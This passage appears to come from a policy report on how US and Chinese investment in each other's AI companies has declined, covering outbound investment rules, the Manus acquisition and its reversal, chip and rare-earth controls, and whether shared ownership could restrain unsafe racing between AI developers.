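The United States and the Soviet Union often adopted joint safety measures after a scare. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between their leaders took hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. That August they and Britain signed a treaty to end nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Public alarm about radioactive fallout had been growing since 1954, when an American test turned out about two and a half times as powerful as predicted and contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. In 1971 the American and Soviet governments agreed to warn each other about nuclear accidents that might lead to war.

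In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and limited missile defences to two sites each. By then each side could destroy the other even after being attacked, so extra launchers added little security. Each side could also count the other's launchers by satellite, which made cheating harder. But the freeze didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s.

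Arms limitation between the United States and the Soviet Union doesn't seem to have depended much on the prospect of trade. Hopes of future trade may have helped, as Copeland's theory implies, which Snyder (2015) reviews in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*. The two countries signed a trade agreement in 1972, but the Soviet Union rejected it in January 1975 after Congress made normal tariffs conditional on freer emigration. Arms talks continued anyway and produced another treaty in 1979, although the United States never ratified it.

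### How much did the ties matter?

The naval race shows that financial ties aren't enough to ensure restraint, and the nuclear competition shows that rivals can restrain themselves without them. Neither case shows how large the effect of ties is. British and German banks did business with each other before and after the two governments sped up warship construction. Americans owned nothing in the Soviet weapons industry in 1960, when the two sides were racing hard, or in 1972, when they agreed to limits. Something other than financial ties must explain most of these changes, but the presence or absence of ties could still have made each race somewhat slower or faster throughout.

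The two races differed in too many ways for a comparison between them to solve the problem. A nuclear war would have devastated both countries, and fear of it could produce restraint that fear of battleships could not. Each side in the Cold War also had only one main rival, while Britain had to consider the French and Russian navies as well as the German one.

Britain and Germany had 71 of the new warships built or under construction in 1914. If financial ties had reduced their building by a tenth, they would have had about 79 without those ties. We cannot tell from the historical record whether the ties had this effect.

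## How far US and Chinese AI investment has separated

Britain and Germany kept most of their financial ties during their naval race, so it can't show what happens when such ties disappear. American money has nearly disappeared from Chinese start-ups. American investors supplied over 20 percent of their funding in 2017 and 2018 and less than 2 percent by early 2025, according to China Innovation Watch, a newsletter that cites the data company Dealroom. Most foreign venture capital left before the United States restricted it. Whether its departure made racing more dangerous depends on whether these investors had ever restrained anyone, which seems doubtful for most of them.

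### American rules on investing in China

On 9 August 2023 President Biden ordered the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The stated concern was that American money and know-how would strengthen China's military and intelligence services. Congress had considered similar rules in 2018 but weakened or dropped them, partly because businesses objected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026).

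The Treasury's regulations took effect on 2 January 2025. They ban some investments and require investors to report others, depending on what the Chinese company's AI is for and how much computing went into training it. Officials don't review each deal. The table lists the conditions for a ban, taken from the law firm Pillsbury's guide *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions*, beside the main conditions for reporting.

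| | Banned | Allowed, but the investor must report it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of the AI system | Only for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes, or the developer intends such a use | Suited to those purposes among others, or meant for cybersecurity or controlling robots |
| Computing used in training | More than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the data are mainly biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations |

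These thresholds still allowed Americans to invest in some of China's best developers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), using 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so V3 needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the amount that triggers the ban. If DeepSeek had wanted American investors and had no military or surveillance plans for the model, Americans could have bought a stake and notified the Treasury afterwards.

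In December 2025 Congress put the programme into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act lasts seven years, adds countries such as Russia and Iran, and allows sanctions on some Chinese companies. A president could have cancelled Biden's order without Congress, but repealing the act would take a vote there. Investors therefore have less reason to wait for relations to improve.

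#### The proposed ban on AI investment

The act left the technical definitions to the Treasury, which proposed them on 22 October 2026. The proposal would ban Americans from investing privately in a Chinese company that develops any AI system. The Trump administration calls any such system a "super intelligence system". Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that the Treasury gave up on computing thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for a single threshold to identify the advanced models. The new definition covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, humanoid robots, self-driving cars and drones. A company that makes warehouse robots would face the same ban as one trying to build AGI, although only the AGI company is in the kind of race this report examines.

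The proposal also makes it harder for a Chinese company to escape the rules by moving abroad. According to Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026), it would cover a company if any of these is true:

- It has its registration, headquarters, management or main operations in China.
- Chinese owners hold at least half of it or control it.
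- It holds stakes in Chinese AI companies and gets more than half of its revenue or profit from them, or does more than half of its spending through them.

Rhodium Group adds that control could come through a contract as well as shares. A start-up registered in Singapore would count as Chinese if a Chinese citizen living in Shanghai could direct its management. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury probably had Manus in mind, since officials struggled to justify reviewing an American fund's investment in that company after it moved to Singapore.

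Comments on the proposal are due by 7 December 2026, and the act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. Until then the 2025 regulations still apply.

#### What Americans could still buy

News reports differ on whether the proposal would cover small deals. Wiseman and Tang write that it would apply only to investments of more than $50,000. Inside BCI, a trade site that covers the proposal in more detail, says the $50,000 minimum exempts small deals only from reporting, not from the ban. The ban covers investments in Chinese AI, so on that reading even small ones would be prohibited.

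The exception for listed shares matters much more. The current regulation, in US Treasury's *Excepted transaction*, lets Americans buy any security traded on a stock exchange or over the counter in any country, and hold Chinese companies through American index funds. It doesn't except purchases that bring rights beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders, which include the power to stop the company from selling all its assets. Inside BCI reports that the proposal would keep the exception for listed shares, with the same limit on extra rights. An American could then spend $10 million on shares in a listed Chinese AI developer but couldn't put $10,000 into a private one.

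The Treasury recently widened this exception. Mir, Laciak and Reissaus, lawyers at Freshfields, explain that a right to nominate directors no longer disqualifies an investor if other minority shareholders in a similar position have the same right. Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) says the exception now includes some activity connected with a company's initial public offering. Some members of Congress, however, want to restrict portfolio investment too, according to the Congressional Research Service. The American fund industry has asked the Treasury to leave the exception unchanged. It argues, according to FindKnowDo's *ICI Urges Treasury to Refine Outbound Investment Rules*, that listed shares are unlikely to threaten national security and that the government can already sanction companies linked to China's military.

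The rules therefore block the investments most likely to bring a Chinese company new money and advice, and allow many that only give the investor a claim on its profits. In the race model, buying Alibaba shares from another investor gives the buyer a stake without narrowing the capability gap. The American rules would be fairly well designed if only shareholders' motives mattered, but they also deny these shareholders the influence they would need to act on those motives.

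### Chinese money in America, and China's own rules

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American companies. Since a 2018 law expanded its powers, it can also review a small stake in a company with critical technology or sensitive personal data if the investor gets a board seat, access to technical information or a say in decisions about the technology. It usually can't review a small stake that comes with none of these. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, CFIUS treats an American-registered company as foreign if foreign nationals control it, so registering a company in America doesn't avoid a review.

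Both inbound and outbound rules make it hard for investors from one country to influence an AI company in the other, but still allow some passive shareholding.

China has restricted foreign ownership for much longer. It bars or limits it in many internet businesses, so companies such as Alibaba sell foreigners shares in a Cayman Islands holding company. The holding company has contracts with the Chinese firms that own the restricted licences, but no shares in those firms. If the contracts failed, a foreign shareholder might have a claim on very little. Since January 2021, China has also required a security review before a foreign investor takes control of a company in important information technology.

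According to *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (Cheng, 2026), newer Chinese rules, in force since 1 July 2026, require approval before anyone transfers export-controlled goods, technology, services or related data overseas. These rules can discourage American investors without mentioning them. For example, a Chinese start-up might want to move its models and staff to a foreign subsidiary in which Americans could invest more easily. If its technology is on the control list, it now needs Beijing's permission to move it, and investors have to allow for the chance of refusal.

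### When the money left

The fullest count of American deals in Chinese AI covers 2015 to 2021 and uses Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up funding. Crunchbase lists 2,299 investments in Chinese AI companies for those years, and American investors took part in 401 of them, or 17 percent. Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of the $110 billion total for Chinese AI companies. The average deal with an American investor was worth about $100 million, compared with about $37 million for the rest.

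The $40.2 billion includes money from Chinese and other investors in the same deals, not just Americans. The American share is unknown, but if it was a third, Americans contributed about $13 billion, or 12 percent of all the money raised. Databases like Crunchbase also miss unannounced deals and don't show whether an investor later sold its stake.

Most figures for later years cover start-ups of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to AI investment. The table lists several of these figures and one AI series that doesn't separate investors by nationality.

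| What the figure counts | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American share of funding for Chinese start-ups | Over 20% (2017–18) | Under 2% (early 2025) |
| Foreign venture capital in China | About $37 billion (2021) | $3.7 billion (2023) |
| Venture capital in Chinese AI from all countries, including China | $23.3 billion (2021) | $7.8 billion (2023), then $10–11 billion a year (2024 and 2025) |
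| Private equity and venture investment in the US by mainland Chinese and Hong Kong investors | $26.1 billion (2021) | $6.0 billion (2025, to 23 December) |

#### Did the rules cause the fall?

The timing suggests that the American rules caused little of the fall in investment. *US dollars exit China's VC market* (Jiang and Chen) reports that foreign venture capital in China fell by 60 percent in 2023, to $3.7 billion, a tenth of its 2021 peak. These figures imply totals of about $37 billion in 2021 and $9 billion in 2022. About five sixths of the fall had therefore happened by the end of 2022, seven months before Biden signed his order and two years before the regulations took effect. In the first quarter of 2024, still before the regulations took effect, S&P Global (2024) counted only 21 venture rounds with American backers, worth $280 million altogether.

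Part of the early decline may have come from investors anticipating limits on outbound investment, which Congress had been discussing for years. But investors had other reasons to leave. From late 2020, the Chinese government cracked down on its large technology companies and made it riskier for them to list in New York, which was how many American funds had expected to cash in their stakes. Rising American interest rates in 2022 also made venture investments less attractive everywhere.

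Chinese investors were retreating too. Venture capital in Chinese AI from all sources fell by two thirds between 2021 and 2023, according to PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market* (2026). It then partly recovered, and AI's share of all Chinese venture investment rose from 11.7 percent in 2023 to 20.5 percent in 2024. American investors don't seem to have joined the recovery. They supplied at most 2 percent of the money for start-ups generally, and if they supplied 2 percent for AI, that would be about $200 million a year. The rules may have done more to keep American investors from returning than to make them leave.

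The Treasury's count of deals doesn't undermine this, and its similarity to the Crunchbase figure is a coincidence. The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, or about 57 a year, and the 401 deals in Crunchbase also come to 57 a year. But the notifications include investments in chips as well as AI, more than one investor may report the same deal, and deals below the reporting thresholds don't appear. The count also omits the amount invested, and Americans would have far less at stake in 57 deals of $5 million than in 57 deals of $100 million.

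#### Who replaced the Americans

Some of the new money comes from the Chinese state. Government-affiliated investment companies took part in roughly 16 percent of Chinese funding rounds in one recent quarter, up from less than 5 percent a decade before, according to KrASIA's *Beijing takes the reins of dollar-starved unicorns*. The article also reports that the share of start-up funding in dollars and not in Chinese currency has dropped since reaching about half in the late 2010s. (That is much higher than the American share in Dealroom's figures, probably because many investors from other countries also use dollars.)

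This change of owners could affect racing in a way that losing foreign stakes alone would not. Private funds mostly want to make money, but state funds may also want China to lead in AI. In the earlier two-team example, a stake improved safety much less when only part of the enmity was about money. State funds may make Chinese developers care more about national rivalry, in which case American shareholders who came back would improve safety less than before. However, state funds that take part in 16 percent of rounds don't necessarily own 16 percent of the companies, and a provincial fund that wants local jobs may care very little about beating the United States.

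Comparing how careful AI companies were before and after 2021 would not isolate the effect of decoupling. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while cross-border investment was declining, and its success set off a rush of investment and competing products. Any increase in corner-cutting after that date could easily be due to ChatGPT rather than the decline in cross-border ownership.

#### Chinese investors in the United States

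Chinese investment in the United States has fallen nearly as far. S&P Global (2026) counted 438 American deals with mainland Chinese or Hong Kong private-equity and venture investors in 2021, 271 in 2024 and 164 in 2025. The amount invested dropped by 77 percent between 2021 and 2025. Julie Fu, a lawyer at Clifford Chance, attributes the decline in Chinese investors to tighter American screening, especially of deals involving technology or data.

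This explanation is more convincing for Chinese money than the equivalent one is for American money, because the 2018 law that strengthened CFIUS was in force throughout the decline. But the law was already in force in 2021, when investment stood at $26 billion, so it can't by itself explain the fall to $6 billion four years later. Stricter enforcement or China's own controls on money leaving the country might explain it. The totals include many companies that have nothing to do with AI, so the Chinese stake in American AI developers must be smaller.

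### The ties that remain

The easiest way for Americans to invest in Chinese AI is now passive ownership of listed companies. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all develop large AI models, and foreigners can buy their shares in Hong Kong. Two younger developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed there in January 2026. Before that, an American would have needed a private deal to invest in either, but now the US exception for listed shares can apply. As more Chinese developers go public, American investment in more of them will be mostly unrestricted, so American shareholdings could grow even while the ban on private deals gets stricter.

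Venture funds can also keep many stakes they bought earlier, since the proposal is aimed at new investments. The largest is probably in ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. Shou Chew, TikTok's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that global institutional investors owned about 60 percent of ByteDance and that three of its five directors were American. Those investors include the American firms General Atlantic and Susquehanna. Because ByteDance is still private, the proposal would normally bar these firms from adding to their holdings.

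#### Owners from third countries

Investors from outside the United States and China can still invest in both countries' AI sectors. American rules don't bind a foreign fund unless Americans control it. However, an American executive at the fund can't direct a banned deal, and Americans can put only limited sums into a foreign fund that might make such a deal.

Abu Dhabi comes closest to being a common owner of US and Chinese AI developers. MGX, an investment company that the emirate backs, bought into OpenAI in 2024. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority was among the investors that agreed in advance to buy shares when MiniMax, a Chinese developer, went public. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX and the Authority, so he has some responsibility for a stake in each company. Both are minority stakes, and nothing suggests that he has used them to ask either company for more testing.

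SoftBank, a Japanese company, has held larger stakes in both a Chinese and a US AI developer, but at different times. It owned roughly 30 percent of Alibaba for much of the 2010s and had sold most of that stake by 2023. It first invested in OpenAI in 2024 and owned roughly a tenth of it by the end of 2025. If SoftBank had kept its Alibaba shares, it would have been a large shareholder in two competing AI developers and might have had some influence over both.

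Third-country investors may find it harder to hold stakes in both American and Chinese AI. The COINS Act directs the government to encourage other countries to adopt similar controls, and Rhodium Group expects Washington to use trade deals to press for this. Faster CFIUS reviews may also be an incentive. A presidential memorandum of February 2025 promised them to investors from friendly countries that avoid partnerships with American adversaries. A year later the Treasury asked for comments on a faster process for investors it already knows, in its *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). A Gulf fund with shares in both OpenAI and MiniMax might one day have to choose between them, and would probably keep the American stake because it has probably put much more money into American AI.

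#### Shares in the newly listed American labs

Banks turned away orders from mainland China and Hong Kong in the initial public offerings of SpaceX and Anthropic. Chinese investors could still buy part of an American lab once its shares trade on an exchange, because a buyer then needs only a broker willing to take the order, and CFIUS doesn't usually review the purchase of a few listed shares. An investment fund in Singapore might buy them for Chinese clients without the lab knowing who the clients are.

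China's limits on taking money abroad would still keep most savers from buying. Those who could would mostly be wealthy individuals and funds, not the people who decide how much testing a Chinese AI developer does.

### Was there ever enough shared ownership to matter?

In the race model, while American developers lead, the most useful stakes are those that Chinese AI companies own in American ones. There have been very few. One example is Tencent's purchase of 5 percent of Tesla in 2017 for about $1.8 billion. Tesla develops software for self-driving cars, but the two companies were hardly racing each other to build the most capable AI.

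Total Chinese investment was also small relative to the value of the leading American companies. If all $6 billion from 2025 had gone into one American lab worth $1 trillion, and a single Chinese developer owned the shares it bought, that developer's stake would be 0.6 percent. With a capability gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, this would raise the leader's safety in the model from 0.300 to 0.302. The much larger sum from 2021 would raise it only to 0.308.

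American holdings in Chinese AI were larger, but the owners were mostly venture funds. The 167 American investors in the Crunchbase data included chipmakers such as Intel and Qualcomm, which sell to AI developers and don't lose when one developer beats another. A California fund that owned a tenth of a Beijing start-up could restrain an American lab only if it also owned part of the lab and persuaded the lab's managers to slow down.

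An investor with stakes in both countries' AI companies might still want one side to win. For example, a fund might have $1 billion in an American lab and $50 million in a Chinese one. If an American victory would add 10 percent to the first investment and wipe out the second, the fund would gain $100 million and lose $50 million, so it would want the American lab to win. It would be indifferent only if its Chinese investment were $100 million, a tenth of its American one. Some funds may have had holdings in that proportion, but few American investors are likely to have chosen their holdings to achieve it.

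Fear of a catastrophe could still make an investor with stakes in both countries prefer caution, but this motive doesn't depend on owning anything in China, since a disaster would hurt a purely American portfolio too.

#### Large stakes without control

Even a very large stake may give a foreign owner little say. In 2005 Yahoo bought about 40 percent of Alibaba. Alibaba's management later moved Alipay, its valuable payments business, to a company that the founder Jack Ma controlled. Yahoo said that it learned of the transfer only in 2011, months after it happened, although Alibaba disputed this. The shareholders negotiated a share of the proceeds if Alipay went public, but they didn't get the business back. An owner with so little control would probably also have had trouble insisting on longer safety tests.

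ByteDance is the best counterexample, because foreigners own most of it and Americans have held a majority of board seats. They may well have influenced how the company is run. But in 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. The American owners collect far more of the profit, but if they wanted ByteDance to slow down and the Chinese government wanted it to speed up, the government would be in the stronger position.

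ByteDance's American investors have an interest in peaceful relations with China, and they could press for this in Washington. That might calm the rivalry a little, as the studies of direct investment suggest, but it wouldn't necessarily make anyone more careful with AI. An investor could favour friendlier relations because they would make it easier for ByteDance to buy chips and train larger models.

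Cross-ownership between the two AI sectors was therefore probably never large enough, or held by the right people, to have much direct effect on safety. The strongest reason to doubt this conclusion is that ownership records are incomplete. Investors often hold shares through the Cayman Islands or through funds that don't name their clients, so some developers and officials may have had larger stakes in the other side than the records show. But a hidden stake would have to be very large to change the result. In the model, a Chinese developer would need to own a quarter of the leading American lab just to raise the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.4.

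## When investment ties are used for coercion

A shareholding too small to restrain a developer could still be used to threaten it. The leverage claim depends on this, because cutting a tie can calm a threatened side only if the tie was part of the threat. Most of what researchers know about economic coercion comes from cases involving payments, chips and raw materials. Shareholdings work differently and often leave the owner more exposed than the company.

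### Hubs that can block or watch

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), who developed the idea of weaponized interdependence, argue that global economic networks tend to concentrate power rather than spread it widely. Businesses tend to join whichever network most others already use, so exchange comes to pass through a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can cut opponents off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also read the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate.

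Their main financial example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973 to make messages cheaper and faster, and partly because they feared depending on a system that one New York bank was developing. SWIFT grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

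A government with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies to exercise it. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States can make American internet companies hand over foreigners' data but has no legal means of making them cut other countries off. SWIFT is headquartered in the European Union, but the EU has no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office and has controlled SWIFT only when its members agreed unanimously. The theory also leaves out markets without a hub, such as oil, which has so many sellers that no single government can easily cut off a buyer.

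Albert Hirschman's older argument is that unequal trade between just two countries can give the less dependent one power over the other. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's. Ending this trade would have ruined many Bulgarian exporters but hardly affected Germany, so Germany could press Bulgaria for favours.

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the practice as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, which requires more than harming a rival. A government that stops a rival from getting something denies it a benefit, but this becomes coercion only if the government offers to lift the restriction when the rival changes its behaviour.

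### What a shareholder can threaten

Investment in AI start-ups has no obvious hub, so a Chinese company that loses an American investor can approach a Chinese or Gulf one. The American investor can sell its shares, vote them, or use what it learns as an owner, but none of these gives it much power over a company with other sources of money.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fund holds $100 million of a start-up's shares and threatens to sell them unless the company spends two more months on testing. The company has already received the fund's money and doesn't have to return it. A hurried sale would bring only $80 million, so carrying out the threat would cost the fund $20 million. The sale might cost the start-up $5 million, because other investors would offer slightly worse terms in the next funding round. If two months of delay would cost the start-up $50 million, it will refuse,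 and the fund will probably keep its shares. A fund that has promised money but not yet paid it is in a stronger position, but only if the company can't find another investor.

Votes help only an owner with enough of them, and Yahoo's experience with Alibaba suggests that even 40 percent may not be enough. Information may be more useful. An investor with a board seat hears about a developer's plans. The US government also gets some information, because since January 2025 Americans have had to report certain Chinese AI deals to the Treasury. If the Treasury bans these deals, as it proposed in October 2026, it will stop receiving the reports.

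The country where a company operates often has more power over foreign shareholders than the shareholders have over the company. In 2023 Russia took control of the brewer Baltika from its Danish owner, Carlsberg, which couldn't move the breweries abroad. China's security review rules let officials order a foreign investor to sell. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that the rules can cover an investor with less than half of the shares if it can materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The rules can also apply to shares bought on a stock exchange.

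A forced sale isn't always a serious loss. In 2019 American officials made the Chinese company Kunlun agree to sell the dating app Grindr, and Kunlun got more than twice what it had paid. Seizing shares without compensation is a much stronger threat than making the owner sell at a fair price.

#### Stock exchanges as chokepoints

Large stock exchanges, unlike individual investors, are hard to replace. For more than a decade, China refused to let American inspectors check the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that threatened about 200 Chinese companies with expulsion from American exchanges if the refusals continued. Beijing agreed to inspections in August 2022, and that December the American inspectors reported that they had full access.

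This episode passes Drezner's test because the United States controlled a hub, had a regulator to enforce its demand, and offered to drop the threat if China complied. Access to American investors can therefore give Washington leverage over Beijing, but here the leverage came from the exchange as a whole, not from any single American shareholder in a Chinese company.

### Manus between two governments

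Manus is the best-documented case of coercion over ownership of an AI company, and both the US and Chinese governments took part. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan and already had Chinese investors, including Tencent, when it released Manus in March 2025. Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding. The company designed it for customers abroad, partly because Manus ran on American AI models that weren't available in China. Several Chinese local governments offered to invest, but the founders declined because they feared scrutiny in Western markets.

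In April 2025 the Californian venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus that valued it at about $500 million, and a Benchmark partner joined the board. The Treasury soon asked Benchmark about the deal, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025). Benchmark's lawyers had concluded that the outbound investment rules didn't apply, because Manus didn't train its own models and its parent company was registered in the Cayman Islands. Republican senators suggested that Congress should act. Other investors also criticized Benchmark, and one compared the deal to funding the Russian space programme in 1972, according to Bloomberg Law's *Benchmark's Manus Deal Sparks Backlash Over Chinese AI* (2025).

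That summer Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. About 40 of its roughly 120 employees in China moved with it, and the company laid off most of the others. It also blocked users in mainland China and dropped a planned Chinese version. The move made the Treasury's inquiry much less of a concern in Washington.

Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for about $2 billion. A Meta spokesperson said Manus would have no remaining Chinese ownership after the deal, according to Fortune (2025). Chinese officials announced a review in January. In March they summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing, questioned them about possible violations of investment rules and told them they couldn't leave China. Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to three people who spoke to the *Financial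 Times*.

#### The order to undo the purchase

On 27 April 2026 China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw. Its one-line statement didn't name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

The law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) notes that China had never before used these security review rules to undo a completed deal. Officials had considered export controls and data rules, but those don't allow them to reverse a change of ownership. A competition review would have taken longer and required published reasons. Zhou thinks that officials worried about losing technology, data and skilled staff to an American rival, and that they saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid Chinese regulation. Fortune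 (2026) points out that moving to Singapore hadn't protected TikTok or the clothing company Shein from political pressure either.

Meta complied, and from the start of June it barred Manus's staff from its internal data and told its own employees to stop using Manus for company projects, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. The founders were then trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. In August a group including three earlier investors, Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, paid Meta $2 billion for it. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) cites a person close to Manus, who said that Benchmark, the largest shareholder before Meta's purchase, did not join the buyback. Tencent took over Benchmark's stake and became the largest shareholder.

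As part of the separation, Manus told some customers it would delete data they had generated since Meta's purchase, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By early September Manus was operating independently again. China Money Network (2026) still described its ownership as unresolved, but Caixin's account from August is more detailed and probably more reliable.

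#### Who had leverage over whom?

| Who applied pressure | To whom | By what means | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US government | Benchmark | An inquiry under the outbound investment rules | Benchmark kept its stake until Meta's purchase |
| US government and Western customers | Manus | Access to American models, money and markets | Manus refused Chinese state money and left China |
| Chinese government | Manus's founders | A ban on leaving the country | The founders took part in undoing the sale |
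| Chinese government | Meta | The order, the founders' situation and perhaps Meta's Chinese advertisers | Meta gave up the company |

Benchmark isn't in the first column because there is no public evidence that it used its shares to pressure Manus. Benchmark may have encouraged Manus's move to Singapore, which helped with Benchmark's own legal problem, but Manus also had commercial reasons to move.

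Meta is American and Manus was in Singapore, so it is unclear why Meta obeyed China's order. One possible reason is that Manus's founders were in China and couldn't leave, and an AI company is worth much less without its founders. Another is that China could have put at risk much of the roughly $18 billion Meta received in 2024 from advertisers based in China, about nine times what it paid for Manus. If these were Meta's reasons, Beijing's leverage came mainly from the founders and advertisers rather than from the shares in Manus, which were the subject of the dispute.

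The American owners lost little money. Meta got its $2 billion back after about eight months, so at 4 percent interest the delay cost it around $50 million, plus whatever it had spent on integrating Manus. Benchmark had invested at a quarter of the valuation Meta paid, and it presumably kept its profit because it stayed out of the buyback. Meta's greater loss was access to the technology and the team.

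Beijing's order fits denial better than coercion, because there are no reports that China offered to withdraw it in return for something. It could have served as a bargaining chip, since it came weeks before a planned summit between President Trump and President Xi (Quartz, 2026). It may still have been a threat to others. Semafor's *Manus-Meta breakup could spell trouble for AI startups* (2026) argues that the real targets were future companies like Manus, whose founders now know that moving abroad may not let them sell to an American buyer.

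The Manus case provides no evidence that anyone lost a restraint on unsafe racing. Manus built its product on other companies' models and wasn't competing to build the most capable one. Americans and Chinese owned the company together before December 2025, and both possible outcomes would have separated them. Meta's purchase removed the Chinese owners, and the buyback replaced the largest American owner with Tencent.

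### Leverage through chips and rare earths

Advanced chips fit the theory of weaponized interdependence much better than shares do. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large models, a Taiwanese company makes them, and a single Dutch company builds the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. All three rely on American technology, and the US Commerce Department's licensing system covers many foreign products made with it. In October 2022 the department stopped sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, and a year later it stopped sales of the weaker versions Nvidia had designed to meet the limits.

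Chinese developers slowed less than many people expected. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of the weaker chips, and in January 2025 it released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding four months after OpenAI previewed o1. But the controls still hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on chips made by China's Huawei.

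Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources as saying that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres.

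Slower releases aren't necessarily safer. Moonshot might use the extra months for testing, but safety tests also need computing power, and a company that has lost most of its chips might save the rest for training.

China's strongest leverage is over rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and electronics. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals. Some American factories ran short of the metals, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week.

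Rare earths affected Chinese AI mostly by giving Beijing bargaining power. In April 2025 the United States blocked sales of the H20, another chip that Nvidia designed for China. It reversed the decision in July, which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said was part of an agreement over rare-earth magnets. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the reversal, so rare earths may not fully explain it. In October Beijing announced much wider rare-earth export controls that would have required case-by-case approval for some uses in advanced chips and military AI. The two governments then agreed to suspend their newest export restrictions for a year. China's leverage therefore probably sped up its AI developers by increasing their access to chips.

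### What less leverage does to racing

#### Calming the threatened side

Threats to cut a country off can alarm its government. When Western governments considered excluding Russia from SWIFT after the 2014 crisis in Ukraine, the Russian prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, promised a reaction "without limits", and the head of a large Russian bank said that exclusion would put the countries on the verge of war, according to Farrell and Newman. Fear of being cut off can also make companies hurry. Chinese technology companies have repeatedly stockpiled chips before new American controls took effect. Copeland's trade expectations theory implies that if a tie creates this fear, removing the tie might help once the separation is over.

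Russia's later behaviour makes this less convincing. It built its own payment messaging system, sold most of its US government bonds in 2018, and then invaded Ukraine in 2022. Western governments froze about $300 billion of its reserves, so Russia was still vulnerable, but being less dependent on the West had not made it more cautious and may have made the consequences of an attack seem easier to withstand.

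Chinese AI policy hasn't become noticeably less urgent either. American investors had almost stopped funding Chinese start-ups by early 2025, yet O'Melveny describes China's latest Five-Year Plan as doubling down on home-grown AI. Washington tightened its chip controls over the same years, so Beijing might have pushed even harder if American investors had stayed. But if their departure did reduce the urgency, the reduction was too small to detect alongside the effect of the chip controls.

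#### Losing a tool that could enforce safety

Leverage can make a foreign company accept outside supervision. In April 2018 the United States banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had violated sanctions on Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. To get the ban lifted, it paid a $1 billion fine, replaced its board and agreed to ten years of monitoring by a compliance team chosen by the US government. A government with similar power over an AI developer could in principle demand safety tests and send people to check them.

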